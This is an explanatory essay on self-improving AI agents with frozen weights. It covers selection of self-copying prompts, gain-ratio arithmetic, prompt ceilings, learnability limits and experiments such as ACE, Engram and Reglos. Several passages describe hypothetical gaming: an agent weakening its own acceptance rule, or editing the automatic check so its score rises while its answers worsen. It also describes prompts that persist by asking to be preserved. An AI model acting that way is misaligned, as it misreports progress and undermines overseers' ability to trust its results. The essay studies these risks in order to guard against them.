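None of the quantities in this arithmetic refers to how good the text is. A prompt with a high q or a large m persists whether it improves the agent, does nothing or makes it worse. Evolutionary biology has a standard way to express the connection. Let w_i be the number of copies that text i leaves in the next round, and let u_i be its usefulness, such as the points it adds on held-out tasks. If the copies are exact, the average usefulness in the next round is the average of w_i·u_i divided by the average of w_i. Subtracting the old average gives

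Δū = Cov(w, u) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more useful texts tend to leave more copies. This is the selection part of the Price equation. Copying raises average usefulness only if the covariance is positive.

Suppose an agent's notes contain equal numbers of two texts. One helps with the task and leaves an average of one copy per round. The other is useless but ends with a request to preserve it, and leaves an average of 1.2 copies per round. After ten rounds, the useless text outnumbers the useful one by about six to one.

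*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, a system in which the biologist Thomas Ray released a handwritten self-replicating program and let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time. Some descendants became parasites. In other systems, self-replicating programs emerged without a designed ancestor, so an undesigned origin is possible in principle. But some of these replicators mainly copy a description, which the surrounding system turns into a new program. A self-copying prompt similarly depends on its model to read and reproduce the text, and it can spread without adding to the model's ability to do so.

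When a person or program keeps texts because they help, the more useful texts tend to be copied more. A programmer who deletes bad lines from an instruction file creates this positive covariance between usefulness and copying, and so does an evolver that tests each revision and discards those that lower the score. This selection favors useful text only to the extent that the test measures usefulness.

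Text can persist for reasons other than making an agent more capable. Induction heads copy whatever is in the context window, and users share a persona because they find it moving. Stenzel and colleagues regard convergence on a fixed text as a limitation, since a general intelligence that reads its own output should produce new ideas. They suggest penalising models for converging, or adding noise to the exchanges between them.

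A file that keeps every note forever has no selection. Each note leaves exactly one copy, so the covariance between a note's usefulness and its number of copies is zero, and the average usefulness stays the same. Any improvement has to come from new or rewritten notes that are better than the old ones, so it depends on how well the agent writes.

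## What would make the gains compound, and what limits them?

An agent's gains compound if its better notes also help it write the next set. How far this could go depends on how quickly the gains shrink or grow each round, the best result a frozen model can produce with any prompt, and how the agent finds out whether a change has helped.

### The gain ratio

Let J_t be the agent's score on held-out tasks after round t. The gain in that round is g_t = J_t − J_{t−1}, and the gain ratio is

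r_t = g_t / g_{t−1}

If the first gain is g and the ratio has the same value r in every round, the total gain after n rounds is

g + gr + gr² + … + gr^(n−1) = g(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total gain approaches g/(1 − r). With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.5, the agent eventually gains 20 points, 18.75 of them in the first four rounds. With r = 0.9, it eventually gains 100 points, but it needs 22 rounds to reach 90. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit in this model. With r = 1, the agent gains 10 points in every round. With r = 1.1, each round adds more than the last, and the agent has gained 714 points after 22 rounds.

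The total is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten. An experimental estimate of 0.9 ± 0.1 would therefore be compatible with both a total of 50 points and unlimited growth.

A real agent's ratio need not stay constant. Gains of 2, 4, 8, 8, 4 and 2 points begin with a ratio of 2 and end with a ratio of 0.5, for a total of only 28 points. A few early rounds of accelerating gains are therefore weak evidence of a runaway process. The total can also grow without limit while every ratio is below 1, provided the ratios rise towards 1. This happens if round t adds 10/t points (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), but the growth is slow, and the total takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 100 points.

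### Capped scores and the length of a round

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot show runaway growth. If an agent starts at 40%, gains 10 points in the first round, and each later gain is 1.1 times the previous one (r = 1.1), its score would pass 100% in the fifth round. The measured ratio therefore has to fall by then, regardless of how the agent's capability is changing.

The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose an agent gets half its tasks right, and its ratio of right to wrong answers then doubles every round. Its scores are 50%, 66.7%, 80%, 88.9% and 94.1%. The gains in percentage points shrink each round, with r falling from 0.8 to 0.59, but the gains in the ratio of right to wrong answers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so r is 2. Neither scale is wrong, but an experimenter who wants to detect acceleration should choose a scale before seeing the results, and it should have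 no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

A round may also produce no gain, and the next ratio would then divide by zero. Rounds without gain are common in practice. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an eight-day run in which a system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. For a run like this, comparing gains over longer stretches makes more sense than comparing them over single proposals.

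The run averaged about two hours per proposal and 27 hours per accepted improvement. How quickly capability grows depends on these times as well as on r. If each round gains 1.1 times as much as the last but takes 1.2 times as long, the gain per day falls by about 8% each round, even though r is above 1. If each round took half as long as the last, an agent whose first round took a day would complete infinitely many rounds within two days, but real rounds can't keep getting shorter like this because generating text and running tests take some minimum time.

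Increasing compute can hide a slowdown in the same way, since an agent can keep r high for a while by using more each round. Ren and colleagues propose tracking an agent's held-out performance over many rounds within a cumulative resource budget.

### What has to improve

The idea that gains might compound dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that an "ultraintelligent machine" could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback does not require a single program that rewrites itself. Several AI agents, people and automatic tests could share the work, as long as the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity to make more.

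For an agent that edits its harness, two things determine the size of a gain. One is the evolver's skill, a_t, and the other is the supply of useful changes still within its reach, o_t. If the gain is simply their product, then

r_t = (a_t / a_{t−1}) × (o_t / o_{t−1})

An evolver usually finds the easy changes first, so o, the supply of useful changes, tends to fall. Suppose it falls by 20% per round. If the evolver never gets better, r is 0.8. If its skill rises by 10% per round, r is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the gains still shrink even though the agent is getting better at improving itself. Its skill would have to rise by 25% per round to hold r at 1. The supply of useful changes can also grow, for example when an agent builds a tool that makes new kinds of edit possible. This is only a rough model, but under it a better evolver is not enough to make r exceed 1.

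Gains also depend on more than the evolver's skill at writing edits. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) uses "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and includes the improver among the things an agent might change. Duan et al. (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish what a new version of an agent can do from how reliably the selection process identifies an improvement.

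Selection tends to get harder as an agent improves. Suppose an evolver proposes 1,000 edits, of which 100 would help, and a test accepts 80% of the helpful edits and 5% of the others. The agent keeps 80 helpful edits and 45 unhelpful ones. Later, when only 10 edits in 1,000 would help, the same test accepts 8 helpful edits and about 50 unhelpful ones, so the share of accepted edits that help drops from 64% to 14%. If some of the unhelpful edits do harm, the agent can start to get worse. To keep r high, the agent would need to improve its tests as well as the edits it proposes.

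### The ceiling for a frozen model

Let J(f, p) be the average score of the frozen model f on some set of tasks when it reads the prompt p. If the prompt can have at most L tokens, the number of possible prompts is finite (about V^L for a vocabulary of V tokens), so one of them must give the best score:

J* = max over p of J(f, p)

A loop that changes only the prompt is a search through this set, so its total gain can never exceed J* minus the starting score. The gain ratio may be above 1 for a while, but the gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

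This ceiling may still be far above the model's ordinary performance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,000 possible prompts, and people have tried almost none of them. In Lin and colleagues' data-query example, a single written procedure corrected the agent's mistake. A model may also be able to carry out a method it would never have thought of, much as a student can follow a proof without being able to find it. A prompt containing that method would let the model score far better with no change to its weights.

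But an agent can't necessarily find a prompt just because it exists. The best prompt for opening a locked file contains the password. That prompt counts towards J*, but an agent that doesn't know the password can only find it by guessing. Similarly, the best prompt for a fixed test of 100 multiple-choice questions is a list of the answers, so J* on that test is close to 100% for almost any model that can look up an answer in a list. J* is only informative for a broad range of tasks whose answers would not fit in the prompt.

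Besides a prompt, most harnesses include files, tools and code that can call the model many times. The same argument applies if harness size and computing time per task are capped, though the ceiling is higher. Training the model on what the agent has found would replace f with a different model, with its own ceiling.

### What a frozen model can compute

If memory and time are unlimited, adding external memory expands what a language model can compute. On its own, a deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, which cannot carry out every algorithm. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) gave a frozen Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an external memory and used prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can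 run any program if it has enough time and storage.

The machine, U_{15,2}, has 15 states and a tape of 0s and 1s. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. At each step, ordinary software fetched the current prompt from memory, inserted the symbol at the current position on the tape, and passed the text to the model. The model's answer gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt. For example, in state A with a 0 on the tape, the correct answer is to write 0, move right and go to state B. Schuurmans restricted the software to operations that a finite automaton could perform, so that the software could not be the source of the universality.

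To prove that the simulation worked, Schuurmans only had to check every combination of state and symbol. There were 29, because one of the 15 states ignores the symbol. The model always chose its most probable token and answered all 29 correctly, so every longer computation must also be correct.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for prompts without an external memory. They designed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a vocabulary of 23 symbols. For every function that a computer can calculate, there is a finite prompt that makes this transformer calculate it for any input. The prompt is a program in a very simple language. As the transformer runs the program, it records each step and reads the record to work out what is currently in the program's memory. The record is essential because transformers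 that must answer immediately cannot even compute whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

A program that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs at most t log t steps of written record, up to a constant factor, so using one fixed transformer for every program adds relatively little computation. But Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, and the number of digits of precision the transformer needs grows slowly with the length of the computation. Their theorem does not apply to a trained model such as Claude. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) closes part of this gap by showing that a language model with no external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine if it can write an unlimited amount of text.

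These results remove the possible objection that a frozen model cannot, even in principle, perform some computations an improved agent would need, but they give much less support to the 2023 claim itself. A 1990s computer with enough storage is also universal. With unlimited time and memory, the weakest universal model can compute everything the strongest can, so universality does not help predict which agents will improve, or how fast. The proof by Qiu and colleagues obtains the right prompt by translating a program that already computes the function, and an agent trying to improve itself does not have that program yet.

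Universality also does not imply speed. Schuurmans's simulation used a 540-billion-parameter model to change one symbol at a time, while an ordinary processor performs billions of operations per second. An agent that needed to run an algorithm would do better to write normal code and execute it.

It also does not imply reliability. Rare errors add up, as in Turchin's counter, and with an average of one error per 10,000 steps, a 10,000-step computation succeeds only 37% of the time. Schuurmans avoided this problem by checking every input the model could receive, which is impossible for an agent that reads emails and edits software. Even with only 29 inputs, some other models failed, and Schuurmans had to write the prompts without instructions of the form "if this, then that, else something else" because Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow them. Models have improved greatly since then, but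 the proof still covers only the behaviour that Schuurmans checked.

### Does a finite context window cap learning?

In 2023, a commenter objected to Samin's post on the grounds that the context window is finite. Real tasks are full of unpredictable exceptions. For example, a DNA printer might need an unusual format for certain commands, or a stock-trading website might break the usual conventions in a few important places. A model that can update its weights learns these exceptions from experience, but a frozen model has to read about them in its prompt, where every line that prevents one error takes space from something more valuable. The commenter concluded that a frozen model would keep making basic errors forever.

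This would be correct if the agent had to read all its notes for every task. Huntley estimates that about 170,000 tokens are usable, so 3,400 lessons of 50 tokens each would leave no room for the task. But the agent can write the lesson about the DNA printer in a file and open it only when it uses the printer. The space it needs then depends only on the lessons the task requires. If a task requires 20 lessons, they take up 1,000 tokens, whether the agent has stored a thousand lessons or ten million. Schuurmans's result is the extreme case, since the model in the simulation read only a short prompt at each step while its memory could grow without limit.

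Storing lessons outside the prompt saves space, but the agent then has to find the right ones. If a task depends on 20 lessons, an agent that usually finds each one will still often miss at least one. It may also have no reason to search, since an agent that doesn't know a website has an unusual button won't look for notes about it. A good index helps, but the index takes up space too, and as the number of lessons grows the agent has to search it in stages.

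The objection is also partly right about tasks that require a lot of knowledge at once. An agent translating a language that the model never saw in training might need thousands of words and rules for a single page. Some skills, such as recognising a tumour in a scan, are hard to put into words. Written notes can point an agent to the right features, but they may never match training on many thousands of examples.

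Bounded memory can limit learning in principle. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that some classification problem is learnable on a general-purpose computer but becomes unlearnable in general if the learner switches to a machine with a fixed, bounded memory. For an agent with files, the relevant bound is the size of the disk, which is millions of times larger than the context window.

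### What an agent can work out and what it has to be told

An agent that thinks for longer can work out the consequences of the information it already has. It can find a mistake in a calculation, prove a theorem, or discover a faster way to sort a list and run the code to check the speed. But if neither its training nor its files contain any trace of which format a DNA printer accepts, it can't work that out by thinking, so someone has to tell it or it has to try the printer.

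Information theory makes this distinction exact. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, and let I(W; X) be the amount of information that X carries about W. If an agent receives nothing from outside after round 0, it computes every later harness H_t from the frozen model f, the first harness H_0 and perhaps some random numbers. It follows that

I(W; H_t) ≤ I(W; f, H_0)

More rounds cannot add information about W that was not there at the start. But under this inequality, a fact counts as present even if deriving it would take centuries. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can compute them all. An agent could therefore gain a great deal from computation alone in mathematics, games and some kinds of programming, where it can check its own results exactly and with little computation. Gains are most likely to compound without outside help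 in these areas, if they do so at all.

In other tasks, waiting for outside feedback limits the pace. If an agent needs to know whether customers prefer a new design and they take a day to reply, thinking a thousand times faster barely shortens the round. The gain ratio might still be above 1, but the agent can complete only one round per day.

Sometimes both sources contribute. *Verify by Doing* (2026) studies a frozen model that edits its own instructions for doing a task and for checking the result, without seeing any benchmark scores or expert answers. The model can still read the task materials and use tools, and a tool's error message gives it outside information even if nobody grades the final answer. The rules for accepting edits stay fixed, and the system resets these instructions after each task. Any gains therefore help with the current task but cannot accumulate across tasks.

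In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints on self-improving systems.

### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is a theoretical design for a program that validates changes to itself in the strictest possible way. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving from axioms about its hardware, environment and goal that the change will increase its expected success. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it should have expected to do harm.

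An agent that must prove a change will help before accepting it may never accept one. Nobody can write down axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a new sentence in its instructions, so no agent could prove that adding the sentence would help. Today's self-improving agents instead test a change on some tasks and keep it if the score goes up. This is practical, but the evidence comes from a limited number of tasks.

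Wang and colleagues ask when learning from such limited evidence remains reliable. The agent in their model still needs a proof before it makes an edit, but it only has to prove that the edit would immediately increase its utility, a score it computes from the evidence it has. A valid proof can therefore support a useless edit, for example if the spreadsheet agent proved that writing down the March total would raise its score.

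Wang and colleagues' main theorem uses a standard measure of flexibility called the VC dimension. For a set of rules that sort examples into two classes, it is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. They illustrate it with polynomials. Polynomials of degree d, which label a number by the sign of the result, can label any d + 1 different numbers in every possible way. An agent free to raise the degree to 19 can therefore fit 20 examples perfectly even if coin tosses decided their labels, so a perfect fit gives it no reason to expect success on new examples.

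A self-modifying agent can change the set of rules it chooses from. Wang and colleagues therefore take every set that the agent could reach by following its own policy for accepting edits, and combine them into one large set, G. The theorem states that the agent can learn reliably if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K

"Reliably" here means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a single number of examples is enough for every distribution of the data. The limit has to apply to the combined set because each separate set might contain only one rule, giving it a VC dimension of zero, while together they contain every possible rule.

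The proof applies a classical theorem of learning theory to this combined set, so it inherits that theorem's assumptions. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, that the validation data are independent of the training data, and that every answer is either right or wrong. It also assumes that the agent changes one part of itself while the others stay fixed, and its result covers the number of examples but not computing time. Real agents violate several of these conditions, since they change many parts at once and their actions influence which data they see.

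For an agent that edits a prompt of limited length, the condition holds automatically if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A finite set of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, which is about 16,600 for prompts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. But an agent that can add notes forever could store the answer to every question it has seen, and so fit any set of examples whatever their labels. No finite K then exists, and the guarantee no longer holds.

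An agent that loses the guarantee may still succeed. The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution of data, and large neural networks often do much better on real data than such theorems would predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An evolver that writes sensible general rules may also do well without any formal limit. The theorem also does not determine r, because an agent that satisfies the condition might gain one point and then stop improving.

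Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions for accepting an edit, which they call "Two-Gate". The new set of rules must lie within a family whose VC dimension is at most K, fixed in advance, and the error on the validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε allows for chance. With n validation examples and a probability δ of being misled, ε is proportional to

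√((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 10 and δ is 0.05, then 1,000 examples give ε ≈ 0.114, so the error would have to fall by at least 23 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, a fall of 2.3 points is enough. These bounds are conservative, and a practical test of two particular versions needs far fewer examples. But even then, detecting a gain one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many examples. With r = 0.9, the gain per round shrinks to a tenth after 22 rounds, so an agent needs more and more test examples to detect its own progress.

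The rule also limits how many edits the agent can accept, because each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. If τ is one percentage point and the lowest possible error is 10%, an agent that starts at 40% can accept at most 30 edits.

*RRSI* (Lee, 2026) applies a looser version of the same idea to harnesses. The system limits how many edits a proposal can combine, screens out edits that would help with only one benchmark, and removes changes that are too small or too expensive. Its largest gain was 14.1 points on the tasks that guided the edits and 4.7 points on five other benchmarks. Much of the improvement may therefore have been specific to the original tasks, even with these restrictions.

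### Who improves the agent, and who judges the result?

The Two-Gate rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it. An agent that can edit its own acceptance rule might lower the threshold to let through more edits that look useful. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the rule fixed, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring that every change to it preserve the limit on flexibility. They do not claim to have fully solved the problem, since the mechanism that checks those changes also needs protection.

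In *Generalized Agent Iteration*, Yuan (2026) compares such systems using two questions. The first is whether the mechanism that improves the agent is part of the agent, and the second is whether the standard that measures the improvement has a basis outside the agent. The framework extends generalized policy iteration, a classical account of reinforcement learning in which a learner repeatedly evaluates and then improves its way of acting. In that account, both the method of improvement and the basis for evaluation lie outside the agent. Yuan uses the term recursive self-improvement when the improving mechanism is part of the agent. The answer to the second question determines whether a system is "anchored", a case of "goal drift" or "fully self-referential".

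In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the part that changed did not include the improver or the standard. In the spreadsheet agent, it included part of the improver but not the automatic check. In the "self-evolving" prompt from 2023, it included both the improver and the standard.

The first question matters for compounding because an agent that cannot change its improver has fewer ways to raise the skill a_t, though it may still have some, for instance if the evolver can use tools that the solver has built. The second question determines whether the measured gain ratio reflects real improvement, because an agent that sets its own standard can report growing gains forever by making the standard easier. If the spreadsheet agent could edit the automatic check, it could make the check accept totals that include refunds, and its score would rise while its answers got worse. *Grounded Recursive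 Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) allows changes to the improvement procedure itself, but guards against this problem by measuring the results on tasks that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

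## How much do self-written notes improve an agent whose weights are fixed?

Notes that an agent writes for itself can greatly improve its results on new tasks. In the best-known experiment, such notes raised a frozen model's score on a benchmark of everyday computer tasks from 42.4% to 59.5%, but the same method gave no consistent gain on a more varied benchmark.

### How ACE builds a playbook

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name (ACE), in which an agent's notes form a "playbook", a list of short, separate entries. The method has three roles. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector extracts lessons from the record of the attempt and any feedback. The Curator turns those lessons into new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. The Generator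 is the solver, and the Reflector and Curator together are the evolver. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 played all three roles, so a stronger model could not pass its knowledge to a weaker one.

Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it helped or did harm. In the documentation for OpenJarvis' *ace_optimizer*, an implementation of ACE, the sample entry advises keeping exact fractions in unit conversions until the final rounding, and its counters show five helpful uses and no harmful ones. The code also removes entries that are nearly the same in meaning and can prune the playbook when it gets too long. This makes useful entries more likely to survive, though the counters depend on the model's own judgement of what helped.

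ACE makes small edits because rewriting all the notes at once can erase most of their content. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. By step 60 of one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

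Each full rewrite of the notes can lose information, as with Turchin's self-replicating prompt. In ACE, the model writes only the new entries, so the old ones stay unchanged.

The collapse is a single example, but Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE with small edits to the playbook and with the model rewriting it each time. On the easier half of the benchmark, the agent averaged 53.3% without notes, 56.9% with rewrites, and 70.3% with small edits, so most of the gain depended on how the agent stored its lessons.

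### Scores, feedback and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as those for email, music and payments. In FiNER, a model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. The table gives the scores in per cent, all with DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Method | When it adapts | Sees correct answers | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
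|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Worked examples | Before the test | Yes | 46.0 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| MIPROv2 | Before the test | Yes | – | 72.4 | 69.5 |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | Yes | – | 74.2 | 69.5 |
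| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | During the test | Yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and examples, while GEPA repeatedly rewrites a whole prompt and keeps the versions that do well. Methods that adapt before the test learn from separate training tasks, while those that adapt during the test learn from each test task after attempting it. ACE scored 59.5% on AppWorld with a warm-up on the training tasks and 56.1% without it, which is still above Dynamic Cheatsheet's score.

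The value of the correct answers varied a lot between benchmarks. On AppWorld, ACE gained 17.0 points with them and 14.8 without them. The difference was probably small because failed code produces an error message that the Reflector can learn from. On FiNER, nothing in the environment shows that a label is wrong. Without the answers, ACE gained 0.4 points when it adapted before the test and lost 3.4 when it adapted during the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading lessons had got into the playbook.

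Some bad lessons in the playbook lowered accuracy only slightly, as long as most were good. When a deliberately harmful Reflector replaced the normal one at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% normally. When the harmful Reflector wrote every lesson, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the score without notes. Using a better Reflector, GPT-5.1, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other roles raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

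Frisk and Hansson (2026), in *Self-Improving LLM Contexts for Agentic AI*, found further evidence that an environment can supply the feedback. They adapted ACE for an agent at the company Recorded Future that searches for information about security threats. Their best version had no correct answers to learn from, but its Reflector could investigate for itself. The agent's first-attempt success rate rose by 15.1 percentage points. Some of the knowledge in the system's notes came from documentation written for people, which Frisk and Hansson also supplied.

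ACE took about 2.6 hours to prepare for AppWorld, compared with 15 hours for GEPA. Much of this time saving is possible because ACE adds entries to its playbook without testing whether they raise the score, whereas GEPA tries its candidate prompts on a separate set of tasks. However, using the playbook more than doubled the text the agent read per AppWorld task, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. In a test with GPT-5.1, caching reduced the cost of this input by 83%.

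### A memory for the optimiser

ACE's evolver, the component that optimises the prompt, follows the same instructions throughout. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Yusen Hu (2026) gave the evolver its own memory, which lasted from one task to the next, to test whether it could also learn from experience. This is closer to the self-referential step in the spreadsheet example, where the agent changed its rule for writing lessons.

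The agent attempted each task only once, as it would in a job where its actions have lasting consequences and it can't retry. Hu tested two versions of the optimiser's memory on AppWorld, one of which started with experience from practice attempts. Neither reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style agent without such a memory. AppWorld's tasks are related and reuse the same interfaces, so notes about the tasks themselves are already useful. That may have left little for the optimiser's memory to add.

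In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with a memory produced a much larger playbook and did worse. Hu suggests that uncontrolled growth of the prompt may hurt performance. But length alone may not be the problem. When Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum length of ACE's context on FiNER from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 78.6%. Their system removed duplicates and pruned old entries, and a larger model read the context.

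*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a system that evolves both its notes and its procedure for writing them. The system reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts, and its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The two results are compatible, since this system could practise on a set of training tasks while Hu's agent had one attempt at each task. An evolver probably needs the results of many revisions before it can learn which kinds work.

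Hu also tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark of 108 tasks that involve several applications and take about 20 turns each (Li et al., 2026, *The Tool Decathlon*). ACE gave no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt, possibly because a lesson from one task rarely applies to the next when the tasks are so varied. Hu could not identify the cause from this experiment, and so examined the failures.

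### What an agent can learn from a failed task

Hu built an automated procedure to audit 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and records of particular attempts. All 74 reports identified a problem with the benchmark, such as an unclear instruction or a faulty check. In 35 of them, there was also evidence that the agent had made a mistake.

In the other 39, the audit did not establish that the agent had made a mistake. An agent that wrote a lesson after every failure would therefore have drawn more than half of its lessons from these cases. For example, if a checker rejects a correct answer because of its date format, the agent might conclude that its calculation was wrong and replace a good method with a bad one.

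Hu chose tasks with frequent failures for the audit, so the results do not give Toolathlon's overall defect rate. Some of the problems might also be too small to cause a failure. An audit of tasks that agents usually pass would help show how often that happens.

Such defects are common elsewhere. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found them in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that use a command line. After they fixed the tasks, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. A faulty benchmark can therefore be good enough to compare agents and still give each agent false information about that agent's mistakes.

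Even a sound test does not show why an agent failed. The cause might be a bad strategy, a misunderstanding of a tool or an unlucky choice of words. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) argues that reflecting on a single failure cannot separate random errors from systematic ones and leads to overly specific rules. An extreme example is the advice on organising files by date in the prompt that GEPA wrote for AppWorld, which includes moving files from March to a folder called Rome and those from April to one called Santorini. These details almost certainly come from one training task and would mislead an agent on most others.

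An agent can avoid some of these errors by waiting until the same problem appears in several tasks, or by running an experiment. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that first replays a failed attempt to see whether it fails again. The system can then remove or replace a suspicious step and replay the rest. If the failure disappears, that step probably caused it. In earlier trials for the same work, letting the optimiser revise itself had helped when it could check its edits by running them. Replays require extra computation, and they are impossible for actions that an agent cannot repeat, such as emailing a customer.

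### Notes that carry an investigation forward

Notes can also help an agent continue work that is too long for one session. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) describes Engram, a system in which a series of agents works on the same engineering problem. Each agent starts with an empty context window and reads a "Research Digest" from its predecessors. It designs and tests solutions, then adds a summary of what it tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. The code and full results go into an archive that later agents can search.

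One problem was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to many others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Karimi and colleagues ran each method ten times with OpenAI's o3 model and allowed 100 tests of candidate solutions per run. Engram's solutions cost $662 on average, according to *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a blog post by one of its developers. The averages for other AI systems were $706 for Glia, $719 for FunSearch, $728 for OpenEvolve and $782 for Evolution of Heuristics. The best published human design cost $626, and Engram reached $622 with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

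The most informative comparison is with Glia, which also uses agents that reason and run experiments. Karimi and colleagues ran four Glia agents independently and kept the best result, whereas the agents in Engram shared their findings. Engram's average result closed 55% of the gap between Glia and the human design. Extra attempts with the same model do not explain this improvement, though other differences between the systems may have contributed.

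The blog post describes a run where the notes made a visible difference. The agents started with a solution that cost $772 and treated the problem as a network of branching routes. A later agent tried to write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form for optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The cost rose to $1,104, and the next attempt failed completely. A system that kept only the best-scoring code would have dropped the idea. But the digest recorded why the earlier agent had tried it, and another agent simplified the program and reduced the cost to $644.

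The same notes could have preserved a mistake. Engram's agents check the digest against the archive and sometimes repeat earlier experiments. In one case, the seventh agent tested a method that the first and third had marked as ineffective, then gave up on it too. Karimi and colleagues leave removing old or poor entries to future work.

Shared notes mattered less on some other problems. The blog post compares Engram with OpenEvolve, which has no such digest, on six other tasks, and the results were almost the same on three of them. Each digest also covered only one problem, so the experiments show that notes helped agents make progress on that problem, but not that the agents became better at research in general.

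### A memory system for personal assistants

A personal assistant has to remember facts that its model could not have learned in training, such as which medicine a user takes. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves this memory in two ways. A frozen model, Qwen3.8-27B, updates a user's record whenever that user talks to the assistant. Separately, a coding agent revises the harness that selects which memories to give the model and how to present them.

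The coding agent was Claude Opus 5.5, and another strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rejected changes that exploited the benchmark's format. Reglos therefore shows what strong models can do for a smaller one, whereas ACE used the same model in every role.

One early change affected how the system handled requests to forget. Originally, when a user wrote "please forget that I take sertraline", the system stored the sentence as something important to remember. It answered none of nine test questions about forgotten facts correctly. The coding agent then changed how the system recorded such requests and added a rule against using forgotten facts. With these changes, the system answered eight of the nine questions correctly, and 12 of 14 in a separate set.

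Four further revisions raised accuracy from 54.2% to 60.7% on 1,317 multiple-choice questions from the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark. The developers had used these questions to choose the revisions, so the gain may be partly specific to them. On 5,000 questions about users that the coding agent had never seen, one more revision raised accuracy from 63.4% to 67.7%. This gain did not come from better text alone, because the revision included a small search model that the developers had trained on conversations with 631 other users. On a set of validation questions, accuracy was 69.6% with the trained search model and 48.3% with an untrained version.

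Yang and colleagues also compared Reglos with simpler methods. With the same model answering, a plain search of the user's old conversations scored 53.3%. Three existing memory systems, Mem0, EverOS and MemOS, scored 45.0%, 53.6% and 53.8%, so their processed notes were at best slightly better than the original text. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several benchmarks and models, with many memory systems doing worse than plain search because they had removed or obscured evidence while organising it. Comparing a memory system only with an agent that has no memory can hide this loss. The processing also uses many tokens. Reglos used about 7.5 times as many to process a conversation history as the history contained.

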